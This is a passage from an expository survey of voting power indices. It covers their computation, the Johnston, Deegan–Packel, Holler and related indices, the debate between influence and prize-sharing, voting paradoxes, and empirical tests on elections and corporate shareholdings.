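The Shapley–Shubik index also depends on the sizes of the coalitions. A second variable, y, can track them if each player's factor is 1 + yx^w. The relevant terms are then yx³, for A, and 2y²x⁴, for AC and AD. With four players, each of these three coalitions has a weight of 2/24, so B's index is 6/24.

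A computer can do this by dynamic programming, updating a table of totals as each player is added. The Electoral College has 51 players but only 538 votes, so the table is short despite the enormous number of coalitions. Matsui and Matsui report that in the late 1990s an ordinary engineering workstation took a few minutes to calculate three indices for every state. California had 54 votes (10.0 percent of the total), a Shapley–Shubik index of 0.108 and a Penrose–Banzhaf measure of 0.466. The corresponding values for states with 3 votes were 0.0054 and 0.023. California therefore had 18 times their votes and about 20 times their power on either measure.

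### How hard the problem is

The table becomes unmanageable when the weights are large and varied, as with shareholders who own millions of shares each. Adding a digit to every weight lengthens the input only slightly but makes the table about ten times as long.

Matsui and Matsui prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether the smallest player in a weighted game has a swing. A given swing is easy to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve a large class of other difficult problems, and nobody knows whether such a method exists. The proof uses the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. They use the numbers as players' weights, add a player with weight 1, and let a simple majority decide. The added player has a swing only if the others can be split into two groups of equal weight, so anyone who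 can tell whether this player has a swing can solve the partition problem.

For example, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 give the game [4; 3, 2, 1, 1]. The last player is not a dummy, because 3 = 2 + 1. It is equally hard to tell whether the two largest players in a game have the same power.

Counting all the swings is harder still. Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou proved that computing the Shapley–Shubik index is #P-complete, which places it among the hardest problems of counting solutions. Matsui and Matsui note that a similar proof works for the Penrose–Banzhaf measure. These results concern the general problem, where weights can be any size, so they do not conflict with the quick calculation for the Electoral College.

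If the weights are huge but the players are few, it helps to divide the players into two halves. A program lists the total weight of every coalition within each half, sorts the two lists and counts the pairs whose sum falls in the range where i is critical. With 50 players, each list has about 34 million entries, while a full enumeration would check about 10^15 coalitions.

For larger games, an estimate is often good enough. Monte Carlo methods estimate the Penrose–Banzhaf measure by drawing random coalitions and recording how often each player is critical. For the Shapley–Shubik index, they draw random orderings and record how often each player is the pivot. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is at most 0.005, however many players there are. In the US Electoral College, this is accurate enough for California, but the standard error for a state with 3 votes is about 6 percent of its Penrose–Banzhaf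 measure and 14 percent of its Shapley–Shubik index. Sampling also can't prove that a player is a dummy, since a player who is never critical in the sample may still have a few swings.

Owen's approximation uses the multilinear extension instead. In a large game, the total weight of the yes votes roughly follows a normal distribution, so a standard table gives the chance that it falls in the range where i is critical. Averaging this chance over p approximates the Shapley–Shubik index. At p = 1/2, the method gives California a Penrose–Banzhaf measure of about 0.473, compared with the exact figure of 0.466. For the smallest states, the estimate is about 4 percent too high.

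People who design voting rules face the reverse problem of finding weights that produce a given distribution of power. Sometimes no rule comes close, because swing counts can take only certain combinations of values. Suppose two players should have 75 and 25 percent of the power under the Banzhaf index and everyone else none. With three players, the nearest possible result is 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, where the differences from the target add up to 0.4. Kurz (2014), in *The Inverse Problem for Power Distributions in Committees*, reports that the differences still add up to at least 0.378 in every simple game with up to 11 players, and proves that they add up to at least 1/8 for any number of players. He left open whether the Shapley–Shubik index has a similar limit.

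## Dividing credit among critical members: Johnston, Deegan and Packel, and Holler, 1978–1983

In 1977 the geographer Ron Johnston used the Banzhaf index in several papers on the decision-making bodies of the European Communities. The political scientist Michael Laver disagreed with this choice in *The Problems of Measuring Power in Europe* (1978). He preferred the Shapley–Shubik index, which he found easier to interpret in terms of bargaining.

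Laver objected that Johnston's index gave a party one point whenever it could destroy a winning coalition, regardless of how many other parties could do the same. He pictured the coalition's members sharing a prize. If two of them can each destroy the coalition, they have equal claims and take half each, and if three can, they take a third each. So a party should score more for a coalition when it is the only member that can destroy it. In the running example [5; 3, 2, 1, 1], a swing count gives A one point for ABCD, where it is the only critical member, and also gives C one point for ACD, where it is one of three.

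According to Felsenthal and Machover, Laver didn't know the Banzhaf index and assumed that Johnston had invented it. In *On the Measurement of Power*, Johnston (1978) credited the index to Coleman and Rae and defended his use of it, but he also made a concession to Laver by proposing a small change to it.

### One unit for each coalition

Under Johnston's change, each winning coalition with at least one critical member is worth one unit, which its critical members share equally. In the running example, A receives 1/2 from each of AB, ABC and ABD, 1/3 from ACD and the whole unit from ABCD, for a total of 17/6. B receives 3/2, and C and D receive 1/3 each. Dividing these totals by the five units gives a Johnston index of 17/30 for A, 9/30 for B, and 2/30 each for C and D.

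The Banzhaf index gives A 15/30. A gains under the Johnston index because it is the only critical member of ABCD, and C and D lose because they always share credit with two others. B gets 9/30 under both indices.

Freixas and Pons (2019), in *A probabilistic unified approach for power indices in simple games*, restate the disagreement in terms of probabilities. Suppose one winning coalition forms and its critical members divide a prize equally. If every coalition with a critical member is equally likely to form, a player's expected share is the Johnston index. If a coalition's chance of forming is proportional to its number of critical members, the expected share is the Banzhaf index. Under the second assumption, ACD is three times as likely to form as ABCD, only because ACD has three critical members and ABCD has one.

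Laver was right to find that assumption about bargaining odd, but Banzhaf's count involves no prize. Felsenthal and Machover therefore conclude that Johnston spoiled a good measure of influence with a correction designed for something else, and that his index has no coherent justification. The index has survived nonetheless, and in *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026) treat Johnston's paper, along with Shapley and Shubik's, as a starting point for measuring pivotal power in networks.

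### Expelling the members nobody needs

John Deegan and Edward Packel also published an index in 1978, and they began with the prize. The title of a later version, by Deegan and Packel (1983), in *To the (Minimal Winning) Victors Go the (Equally Divided) Spoils*, nearly states the whole model. It has three assumptions:

- Only minimal winning coalitions form.
- Each of them is equally likely to form.
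- The members of the coalition that forms divide the prize equally.

The first assumption follows Riker's argument that if a coalition can win without one of its members, the others will expel that member to avoid sharing the prize with them. In ABC, for example, A and B can expel C and take half each instead of a third.

The running example has two minimal winning coalitions, AB and ACD. A receives 1/2 from the first and 1/3 from the second, B receives 1/2, and C and D receive 1/3 each. Dividing each member's total by two gives Deegan–Packel indices of 5/12 for A, 3/12 for B, and 2/12 each for C and D.

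Felsenthal and Machover see no remotely convincing argument for the other two assumptions, and the running example shows why all three are hard to reconcile. A belongs to both minimal winning coalitions and would get half the prize in AB but only a third in ACD. If A is selfish enough to expel C from ABC, A would also always choose AB over ACD, yet the model treats the two coalitions as equally likely.

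### A good that nobody has to divide

The economist Manfred Holler used a third index in a 1978 study of the Finnish Parliament and developed the argument for it in 1982. He assumed that a winning coalition produces a public good, such as a policy, which every member can enjoy in full, so each member of a minimal winning coalition receives the whole unit. A player's value on Holler's public good index is the number of minimal winning coalitions that contain the player, divided by the sum of these numbers over all players. A belongs to two such coalitions and the other three players to one each, so the values are 2/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

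The index is also known as the Holler–Packel index. Haradau and Napel (2005), in *Holler-Packel Value and Index*, characterise it by a "potential", which in a simple game is the number of minimal winning coalitions. A player's count is how much this number falls when the player leaves the game. Removing A reduces it from two to zero, and removing any one of B, C or D reduces it from two to one.

An extra member takes nothing from the others here, so Riker's argument for expelling members doesn't apply. Holler instead argued that larger coalitions form only through luck or because of the members' preferences, and that a measure of the voting rule alone should ignore both.

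Machover, in *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, finds this incoherent. If forming a coalition costs nothing and one person's enjoyment doesn't reduce another's, nobody has a reason to exclude anyone, and "free-riding" has no meaning. He also asks what happens if a larger coalition does form. In the game [4; 3, 2, 1, 1], the first three players can win together, but the first can also win with only the second or only the third. Holler's account doesn't determine whether the second or the third player should go without the public good.

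### The indices on the same numbers

The table compares the three indices with the two older ones.

| Index | Winning coalitions that count | Credit for each critical member | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | all with a critical member | 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Johnston | all with a critical member | 1 ÷ number of critical members | 0.567 | 0.300 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
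| Holler | minimal only | 1 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Deegan–Packel | minimal only | 1 ÷ number of members | 0.417 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Shapley–Shubik | all with a critical member | (s − 1)!(n − s)! orderings | 0.583 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The first four rows differ in only two decisions: whether to count coalitions with surplus members, and whether to divide the unit.

Leaving out coalitions with surplus members makes a bigger difference here than dividing the unit. It removes three of A's five swings and two of B's three, but C and D keep their only one. Their shares double from the Banzhaf index to Holler's, and rise by a factor of 2.5 from Johnston's to Deegan and Packel's. Dividing the unit lowers the shares of C and D by 1/30, whether or not coalitions with surplus members are left out, because C and D are critical only in a coalition with three critical members.

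The Johnston and Shapley–Shubik indices both give A more than half the power, mostly because of ABCD. The Johnston index gives A the whole unit of credit for that coalition because no other member is critical in it, whereas A's Shapley–Shubik weight for it would be just as large if all four members were critical.

### When a lighter voter ranks higher

In a weighted game, a player with more votes can always replace a player with fewer without making a winning coalition lose. Most authors therefore expect a power index never to rank the player with fewer votes higher, a condition called local monotonicity. The Banzhaf, Johnston and Shapley–Shubik indices satisfy this condition, but the Deegan–Packel and Holler indices do not.

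Holler (2011), in *Pathology or Revelation?*, illustrates this with the game [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15]. The minimal winning coalitions are:

- the members with 35 and 20 votes
- the member with 35 votes and any two of the members with 15 (three coalitions)
- everyone except the member with 35 votes

The member with 20 votes belongs to two of these coalitions, but each member with 15 votes belongs to three.

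| Votes | Swing count | Banzhaf | Johnston | Deegan–Packel | Holler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 11 | 0.440 | 0.583 | 0.300 | 0.267 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.200 | 0.188 | 0.150 | 0.133 |
| 15 (each) | 3 | 0.120 | 0.076 | 0.183 | 0.200 |

The member with 20 votes has more swings, but three of its five are in coalitions with the largest member and one of the smallest. The two larger members already have 55 votes, so the small member is surplus and these coalitions don't count. If the 20-vote member had only 15 votes, all three members would be necessary and the coalitions would count. The extra five votes therefore lower its rank by making the small member unnecessary.

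Freixas and Kurz (2014) prove in *The Cost of Getting Local Monotonicity* that this cannot happen if all minimal winning coalitions have the same size. Replacing a lighter member of a minimal winning coalition with a heavier outsider gives another winning coalition. If the new coalition had a surplus member, removing that member would leave a winning coalition smaller than the minimum size, which is impossible. The new coalition is therefore also minimal, so every minimal winning coalition that contains the lighter player but not the heavier one has a counterpart with the two exchanged.

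Freixas and Kurz also studied mixtures of Holler's count and the swing count. In Holler's example, his count can make up as much as two-thirds of the mixture before the member with 20 votes falls below those with 15. Other games allow a smaller share, and the mixtures that satisfy local monotonicity are closer to the Banzhaf index than to Holler's.

### Pathology or warning light

Felsenthal and Machover argued in their 1998 book that an index violating local monotonicity is "pathological" and cannot be a valid measure of power. They later wrote that the Deegan–Packel index has "rather grotesque pathologies". Machover is slightly more flexible about Holler's index. He would accept its strange rankings if the reasoning behind it were convincing, but then someone would have to explain why our intuition is wrong.

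Holler wrote in 1978 that the violation "causes doubt" about his index, and he preferred a Banzhaf-type index for the Finnish Parliament. He later defended the violation, arguing that because votes are a poor guide to power, it makes little sense to judge an index by whether it follows them.

He added that a larger partner can be less welcome. In [51; 45, 20, 20, 15], the two members with 20 votes need one more partner. Both are critical if the member with 15 joins, but neither is if the member with 45 joins. This is a plausible reason for preferring the smaller partner, but it doesn't explain why an index should ignore what the larger partner could do in coalitions that include a surplus member.

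Holler also suggests treating the index as an indicator of possible flaws in a voting rule. He and Napel had argued that violations occur when two opposing camps can both lose or both win, which may be such a flaw. In the first example, if the members with 35 and 15 votes oppose those with 20, 15 and 15, each side has 50 votes and neither can pass anything.

To illustrate the case where either camp can win, Holler imagines five people voting on whether to pollute a lake. The lake is polluted if the first person votes for it or if at least three of the other four do. Holler's index gives the first person 1/13 and each of the others 3/13, even though only the first can bring about pollution alone. Keeping the lake clean requires the first person and at least two of the others, and here the index gives 1/3 to the first and 1/6 to each of the rest. The Banzhaf index gives the first person 11/23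 and each of the others 3/23 for both outcomes. Holler concludes that the strange ranking for pollution may be a sign that the wrong question was asked.

The same reversal occurs in the running example. The smallest groups that can block a proposal are A alone, BC and BD. Holler's index for blocking therefore gives B 2/5 and A only 1/5.

Holler's index is an unreliable way to detect whether two opposing camps can both win or both lose. The running example allows deadlock, since AC and BD both lose, yet the index for passing proposals ranks no player above a heavier one. Checking opposing camps directly is simpler and never misses a case.

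### Counting even fewer coalitions

José María Alonso-Meijide and Josep Freixas introduced the shift index in 2010. It counts a minimal winning coalition only if replacing any member with a weaker outsider would make the coalition lose. Otherwise it works like Holler's index, and a companion version divides the unit as Deegan and Packel do. In the running example, AB and ACD both qualify, so the values don't change.

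They do change in [9; 5, 4, 3, 2, 1], a game that Freixas and Pons use. If we label members by their votes, the minimal winning coalitions are {5, 4}, {5, 3, 2}, {5, 3, 1} and {4, 3, 2}. Holler's counts are 3, 2, 3, 2 and 1, so the member with 3 votes ranks above the member with 4, which violates local monotonicity. The shift index drops {5, 3, 2} because the member with 1 vote could replace the member with 2 and the coalition would still win. The counts become 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, which no longer violate local monotonicity. This example contradicts a remark by Freixas and Kurz that whenever Holler's index violates local monotonicity, the shift index does too.

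But the shift index also has violations where Holler's index has none. In another of Freixas and Pons's examples, which can be written as [7; 3, 3, 2, 2, 2], any three members win unless they are the three weakest. Holler's index gives the stronger members 6/27 each and the weaker ones 5/27. The shift index leaves out the three-member coalitions that contain both stronger members, so it gives the stronger members 3/18 each and the weaker ones 4/18 each.

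In 2016, Felsenthal proposed an index that keeps Deegan and Packel's equal chances and equal shares but counts only the winning coalitions with the fewest members. Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide (2025), in *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes*, explain that he chose these coalitions because members of a smaller coalition get larger shares and fewer people can agree more easily. This removes the inconsistency in Deegan and Packel's model, because A no longer has to treat AB and ACD as equally attractive. It also guarantees local monotonicity, since all the coalitions that count have the same size.

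The drawback is that many critical members get nothing. In the running example only AB counts, so A and B get 1/2 each, while C and D get 0 although neither is a dummy. B also gets as much as A, who has a veto.

Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues extended the index to players who have already formed alliances, using Owen's two-stage model. In the first stage, each alliance acts as a single player, and the smallest winning coalitions of alliances share the prize. In the second, each alliance's share goes to the smallest groups of its members that the alliance's partners need to win. The three researchers applied the extended index to the International Monetary Fund as of March 2025 and found that alliances considerably changed the distribution of power.

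An alliance between C and D in the running example has a similar effect. A can now win with either B or the alliance, and both coalitions have two players. A still gets 1/2, but B falls to 1/4. The alliance gets the other 1/4, and since A needs both C and D to win without B, they receive 1/8 each.

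## What a count of critical votes measures: the dispute since 1971

Johnston's index combined a count of influence with an argument about sharing a prize. Many other writers had confused the two ideas, and Felsenthal, Machover and Zwicker (1998) gave them separate names in *The Bicameral Postulates and Indices of a Priori Voting Power*. I-power is a voter's potential influence over whether a proposal passes, and P-power is a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that goes to the winning side.

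### Influence or a share of a prize

I-power assumes that voters care about policy. Each voter judges the proposal on its merits, and the result affects everyone, however they voted. P-power assumes that voters want to be among the winners. They bargain over the prize beforehand and need to know afterwards who kept the agreement, so P-power makes no sense under a secret ballot.

Only I-power has an absolute size. Machover compares two bodies of seven voters, one deciding by unanimity and the other by simple majority. A voter's chance of being critical is 1/64 under unanimity and 20/64 under simple majority, so each voter has 20 times as much influence under simple majority. An equal share of the prize, however, is 1/7 under both rules.

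Banzhaf objected to the Shapley–Shubik index in 1965 because he thought it unreasonable to treat legislators as players maximising their "expected winnings". He later played down the disagreement and wrote that his measure was substantially in accord with the accepted one.

Coleman made the fuller case in 1971, arguing that a law has its own consequences, which the legislators who pass it usually can't divide among themselves. Leech explains in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* that Coleman also objected to how the index uses the numbers 1 and 0. They only label winning and losing, but the index shares out the 1 as if it were a quantity, and the same quantity in every vote.

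### The case for the Shapley–Shubik index

The index is most convincing when there really is a prize. Coleman himself gave the example of a party convention that nominates a candidate, where the delegations that backed the winner can expect rewards. Parties negotiating over cabinet posts are in a similar position. The number of posts is roughly fixed, so one party's gain is another's loss, and it makes sense for the members' power to add up to one.

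Shapley applied the idea much more widely, writing that in voting games "the acquisition of power is the payoff". One of his examples was the UN Security Council, which Felsenthal and Machover consider a poor choice because its resolutions can help or harm all its members and many other countries.

They think only Shapley's axioms could justify the index, but economists, including Gul in 1989 and Hart and Mas-Colell in 1996, have also derived the Shapley value from explicit bargaining models. These models show that self-interested bargaining can produce the value, but not that legislatures bargain this way.

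The Shapley–Shubik index can also measure influence, with no prize involved. Under Straffin's homogeneity assumption, it is a voter's chance of being critical when all voters share an unknown probability of voting yes. Felsenthal and Machover accept this but say the result is no longer purely a property of the voting rule, because the voters behave like clones. A defender could reply that independent voting is also an assumption about how voters are related.

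### Success, luck and decisiveness

The political theorist Brian Barry attacked both indices in a 1980 article, "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?" He criticized the Shapley–Shubik index much as Coleman had, although he seems not to have known Coleman's paper. He thought the Banzhaf index was even worse and called it "a mere gimmick". He objected that it counts a coalition three times if any one of three members can bring it down, although he would expect such a fragile coalition to form less often.

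This is essentially Laver's objection, and it has the same weakness, since a swing count isn't a prediction of which coalitions will form. Barry also believed that anyone using the Banzhaf index had to treat total power as fixed, but the measure underlying the index doesn't require that.

His own proposal was

success = luck + decisiveness.

Success is the chance that the outcome is the one the voter wants. Luck is the chance of getting that outcome anyway, and decisiveness is what the voter's own vote adds. If everyone votes at random, luck is 1/2 for every voter and decisiveness is half the Penrose–Banzhaf measure. In the running example, [5; 3, 2, 1, 1], B has luck of 1/2 and decisiveness of 3/16, so B's success is 11/16. Barry had unknowingly reinvented Penrose's 1946 measure, which gives the index he had dismissed when rescaled.

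When votes are correlated, most members can be successful even though none is decisive. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes a committee in which 90 percent of the members vote yes and 10 percent vote no. The 90 percent get the outcome they want, but no single member could have changed it by voting differently.

The same can happen in the running example. Suppose all four players always vote the same way, with yes and no equally likely. Everyone is then always on the winning side, but B, C and D are never critical. A is critical whenever they all vote yes, which is half the time. Penrose's identity fails here because each player's vote depends on the others'.

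*A probabilistic synopsis of binary decision rules* (Ruff and Pukelsheim, 2010) defines success and criticality as separate events in the same probability model. It also defines a "success margin", the number of voters who get the outcome they voted for minus the number who don't. Under random voting, the average success margin equals the sum of the voters' Penrose–Banzhaf measures.

That sum is 10/8 in the running example, so on average 1.25 more people get their way than don't. In a body of four, the figure ranges from 0.5 under unanimity to 1.5 when any three votes are enough. Ruff and Pukelsheim prove that simple majority gives the largest average margin and unanimity the smallest. This holds even if votes are correlated, provided that the probabilities stay the same when voters are swapped and when every yes is swapped with no and vice versa.

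### Shares that fall while influence rises

The Banzhaf index discards this total, which makes it unreliable for comparing rules. In [3; 1, 1, 1, 0], the first three voters must all agree and the fourth is a dummy. If the fourth gets a vote, the game becomes [3; 1, 1, 1, 1], and the first voter needs only two of the other three. The first voter's measure rises from 1/4 to 3/8, but their index falls from 1/3 to 1/4 because the fourth voter now has an equal share of a larger total.

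Many people would have concluded from the index that the first voter had lost power. Felsenthal and Machover give a real example of the opposite error. When Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, the measures of all ten existing members fell. Ireland's fell by less than most, so its index rose.

The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis argued in 1999 against applying power indices to the European Union. They noted that the index values of the four Mediterranean members of the Council of Ministers added up to 0.322, but as a bloc the four would have had a value of only 0.247. Garrett and Tsebelis asked why governments would ever form a bloc if doing so reduced their power.

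Felsenthal and Machover replied that the bloc's Penrose–Banzhaf measure would be 0.355, compared with a total of 0.325 for the four countries separately. They also warned against reading such a total as the countries' joint influence, because several of them can be critical at once. In the 1958 Council, the measures of France, Germany and Belgium added up to 0.8125, but a bloc of the three would have had 0.75.

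A better way to judge a bloc is by what happens to each member. Gelman does this for nine people who decide by simple majority, assuming that each bloc casts all its votes the way most of its members want.

| Arrangement | Chance of being critical inside a bloc | Chance outside | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocs | – | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| One bloc of three | 0.391 | 0.156 | 0.234 |
| One bloc of five | 0.375 | 0 | 0.208 |
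| Three blocs of three | 0.250 | – | 0.250 |

When three of the nine people form a bloc, they gain influence and the other six lose some. If those six then form two more blocs of three, they recover some influence, but all nine people end up with less than they had at the start. Gelman compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. The Banzhaf index would not show this loss, because it gives each person 1/9 both with no blocs and with three.

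### The bloc paradox and a change of mind

Felsenthal and Machover had made the same mistake. In 1995 they showed that a voter's Banzhaf index can fall when that voter takes over someone else's votes. They called this the bloc paradox. A simpler example from their later work is [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. If the largest voter annexes one of the smallest, the game becomes [11; 7, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1].

| | Before | After |
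|---|---|---|
| Largest voter's Penrose–Banzhaf measure | 33/64 | 17/32 |
| Second voter's measure | 31/64 | 15/32 |
| Each small voter's measure | 1/64 | 1/32 |
| Largest voter's Banzhaf index | 11/23 | 17/36 |
| Largest voter's Shapley–Shubik index | 11/21 | 8/15 |

The largest voter's Banzhaf index falls from 0.478 to 0.472. Felsenthal and Machover thought nobody could really lose power this way, so they rejected it and concluded that the Shapley–Shubik index was the only reasonable index.

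They reversed this view three years later. The largest voter does gain influence, since its measure rises from 0.516 to 0.531. Its index falls only because each remaining small voter's measure doubles.

Annexing one voter can never reduce the annexer's Penrose–Banzhaf measure. If two voters together can make a losing coalition win, adding them one at a time, in either order, changes the result at exactly one of the two steps. The pair's measure, averaged over all coalitions of the other voters, is therefore the sum of their separate measures. In this example, the sum is 33/64 + 1/64 = 17/32. The rule applies only to pairs, so the bloc of France, Germany and Belgium could have less than the sum of its three members' measures.

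### The bicameral paradox

Felsenthal and Machover now also had an objection to the Shapley–Shubik index, based on the bicameral postulate. As Felsenthal and colleagues state it, this postulate requires the ratios between the powers of an assembly's members to be the same whether the assembly decides alone or is one chamber of a two-chamber legislature.

The Penrose–Banzhaf measure satisfies the postulate if nobody sits in both chambers. Under random voting, adding a second chamber multiplies every first-chamber member's chance of being critical by the chance that the second chamber approves, so the ratios between the members' chances don't change.

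The Shapley–Shubik index violates the postulate. Suppose a proposal in the running example also needs the approval of a fifth player, E. Multiplying each polynomial from the probability method by p, for E's approval, and then averaging gives A 23/60, B 8/60, and C and D 3/60 each. A's index is now 2.9 times B's, up from 2.3 times. The Penrose–Banzhaf measures of A, B, C and D stay in the ratio 5:3:1:1.

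Adding a second chamber can even reverse the index's ranking of two members of the first. For example, a chamber might pass a proposal if at least two of the four members of one committee and at least four of the seven members of another approve it. The index is then 0.087 for a member of the smaller committee and 0.093 for a member of the larger. If all three members of a second chamber must also approve, the values become 0.0201 and 0.0196. The unanimity requirement gives more weight to cases in which most people vote yes, and in those cases members of the smaller committee are critical more often than members of the larger.

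Felsenthal and Machover consider this a real defect that might rule out the index even as a measure of P-power. But the postulate is less compelling for a prize than for influence. A second chamber can claim part of the prize and change which bargains are possible, so it isn't obvious that the first chamber's members should keep the same relative shares. Felsenthal and Machover still regard the index as the best candidate for measuring P-power, though they doubt that the idea of P-power can be made coherent.

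### Random voting and election results

The Penrose–Banzhaf measure depends on the assumption that votes are random. If they are, percentage margins should shrink in proportion to 1/√N as the number of voters N grows, which can be checked against election results. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in the 2000 presidential election, so its percentage margin should typically be about a sixth of Vermont's.

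Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the random-voting model on presidential results in all 50 states from 1960 to 2000. They fitted a curve in which the margin is proportional to a power of the number of voters. The exponent would be −0.5 if voting were random and 0 if size made no difference. The best fit was −0.16.

They repeated the test on elections to US state legislatures, the House of Representatives and the Senate, and on European national elections from 1950 to 1998. They left out races in which the loser had less than 10 percent of the vote. Every exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5.

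In a simulation, the researchers took the presidential vote in each congressional district, removed the national swing, and assigned the districts to states at random. Districts in the same state or region then no longer tended to move together, and the exponent became −0.494, almost exactly the value for random voting. This suggests that large states have wider margins than the model predicts because their voters respond to the same events and share regional loyalties.

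Gelman and colleagues conclude that a citizen's chance of being decisive falls roughly in proportion to 1/N^0.9, which is much closer to 1/N than to 1/√N. This undermines Banzhaf's claim that the Electoral College strongly favours voters in large states. Estimates from election forecasts for 1952 to 1992 also show little relation between a state's size and a voter's chance of being decisive, apart from a small advantage in the smallest states, because every state gets at least three electoral votes.

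The study did not test the Shapley–Shubik index, but its results are closer to Straffin's homogeneity assumption, under which a citizen's chance of being decisive is proportional to 1/N.

The evidence also concerns large electorates, not councils with a few dozen members. In his work on blocs a year earlier, Gelman had used random voting as a default for legislatures when nothing is known about the members' preferences, but noted that correlated preferences make it unsuitable for large elections.

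### Shareholders and control

Companies allow a different test of the indices, because investors and researchers have views about which shareholders control them. Leech calculated both indices for 444 large British companies without a majority shareholder, using every holding above 0.25 percent in 1985 or 1986.

Thousands of smaller holdings were missing from the data, so Leech did each calculation twice. In one version, as few people as possible held the remaining shares, with about 0.25 percent each. In the other, an unlimited number of people held tiny amounts.

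He based his criteria on earlier studies of corporate control and on London Stock Exchange rules, which treat 30 percent of the votes as a controlling holding. The largest shareholder's index should almost always be close to 1 if the holding is above 30 percent, often if it is between 20 and 30 percent, and almost never if it is below 15 percent. A large second shareholder should usually reduce the largest shareholder's index. The table shows how many companies had an index above 0.95 for the largest shareholder, giving a range where the two versions differ.

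| Largest holding | Companies | Shapley–Shubik above 0.95 | Banzhaf above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40% | 19 | 2–3 | 18 |
| 30–40% | 30 | 0 | 11–14 |
| 20–30% | 85 | 0 | 4–10 |
| 15–20% | 42 | 0 | 0–3 |
| Under 15% | 268 | 0 | 0 |

The companies Sun Life and Liberty show the difference. The largest shareholder had about 22 percent of the shares in each, but the second largest had 3.5 percent in Sun Life and almost 23 percent in Liberty. Assuming that as few shareholders as possible held the missing shares, the largest shareholder's Shapley–Shubik index was 0.28 in Sun Life and 0.25 in Liberty, while its Banzhaf index was 0.98 in Sun Life and 0.20 in Liberty.

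Leech rejected the Shapley–Shubik index and found no reason to reject the Banzhaf index. The second conclusion seems generous, because only 29 to 32 of the 49 companies with a holding above 30 percent had a Banzhaf index above 0.95, which falls well short of "almost always". Large rival shareholders explain some of the exceptions. The result can also depend heavily on the missing data. In Berisford, where the largest holding was 5.8 percent, the Banzhaf index was 0.08 in one version and 0.53 in the other.

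The test's design also favours a measure of influence. Leech assumed that good corporate governance prevents large shareholders from taking private benefits at the expense of the others, so there was no prize to divide. His results count against using the Shapley–Shubik index to measure control of a company, but they provide little evidence about its value for studying bargaining over such a prize.

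The Banzhaf index does well here partly because it assumes that small shareholders vote independently. Their votes then nearly cancel out, so a fairly modest holding can settle almost every decision. Gelman and colleagues found that this assumption fails badly for citizens. It may be more accurate for scattered shareholders, who have no party loyalties, but Leech's data contain no votes, so they can't be used to test this.

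Leech lists a few earlier tests with mixed results. Riker studied deputies who changed parties in the French National Assembly in 1953 and 1954, and found no sign that they gained power as measured by the Shapley–Shubik index. In 1988 Steven Brams compared the power of the US House and Senate using the outcomes of their legislative disagreements, and his results favoured the Banzhaf index.

### Measuring the rule alone

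Felsenthal and Machover want to measure a priori power, the part of a voter's power that comes from the voting rule alone. They don't claim that people vote at random. In 1995 Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom had ten votes each in the Council of Ministers, and so had equal a priori power. This did not give them equal influence in practice, which also depended on diplomacy and on what each country wanted. Felsenthal and Machover compare equal a priori power to equality before the law, which does not make people equally successful.

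Garrett and Tsebelis objected that measures based on critical votes ignore governments' preferences and the roles of the European Commission and Parliament. Axel Moberg, who had practical experience of EU decision-making, added that the Council usually negotiates until it reaches consensus. Felsenthal and Machover replied that preferences change too often to base a constitution on them. Britain and Spain, for example, might be far apart on fishing but close on another issue. A model can combine the rules of several institutions, and governments negotiate knowing what would happen in a formal vote.

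They also found support in an alternative that Bernard Steunenberg and two colleagues had proposed in response to similar criticisms. This measure compares how far outcomes are, on average, from a voter's preferred policy and from a dummy's. Suppose the average distance is r to the closer of two options and R to the other. If preferences and proposals are random and perfectly symmetric, a voter with Penrose–Banzhaf measure ψ gets the closer option with probability (1 + ψ)/2. The voter's average distance from the outcome is then smaller than a dummy's by the fraction

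ψ × (R − r)/(R + r).

The new measure is therefore a constant multiple of the old one. Felsenthal and Machover saw this as a vindication, but it doesn't independently support the assumption of random voting, because the symmetry assumptions already make every vote an independent coin toss. The result then follows from Penrose's identity.

The philosophical justification for random voting is the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. Max Albert argued that philosophers had discredited the principle long ago. Felsenthal and Machover replied that its well-known contradictions arise when there are infinitely many possibilities, whereas n voters can divide in only 2^n ways.

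But even with four voters, ignorance can be described in more than one way. If all 16 divisions are equally likely, A's chance of being critical in the running example is 5/8. If each number of yes votes from 0 to 4 is equally likely, and all divisions with the same number of yes votes are equally likely, the chance is 7/12, which is A's Shapley–Shubik index. Neither calculation uses any information about the individual voters. Gelman and colleagues make the general point that treating all voters equally doesn't require treating all combinations of votes equally.

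Some conclusions hold under either description. Luxembourg was a dummy under the 1958 rule regardless of the members' voting habits. The players in a weighted game also rank in the same order under both descriptions. The defence works well for such findings because they depend mainly on the rule.

It is much weaker for the square-root rule, which depends on how often millions of citizens split almost evenly. Gelman and colleagues agree that a constitution should ignore temporary preferences, and they don't suggest giving Utah or Massachusetts extra electoral votes for reliably supporting one party. But they found the same relation between size and closeness in every electoral system they examined, and see no reason to ignore such a stable pattern. Felsenthal and Machover also recommend a priori power as the best long-term estimate of actual power when nothing else is known, and evidence about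 how people vote can count against that estimate.

The difference affects how many votes each nation should get in an assembly. Penrose wrote that a nation of 400 million should have ten times as many votes as a nation of 4 million. If a citizen's chance of being decisive is proportional to 1/N^0.9, the larger nation should have about 63 times as many. Gelman and colleagues preferred weights proportional to population because that rule is close enough and easier to explain. It would give the larger nation 100 times as many votes.

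## Abstention, and coalitions that no single member can break, 1983–2026

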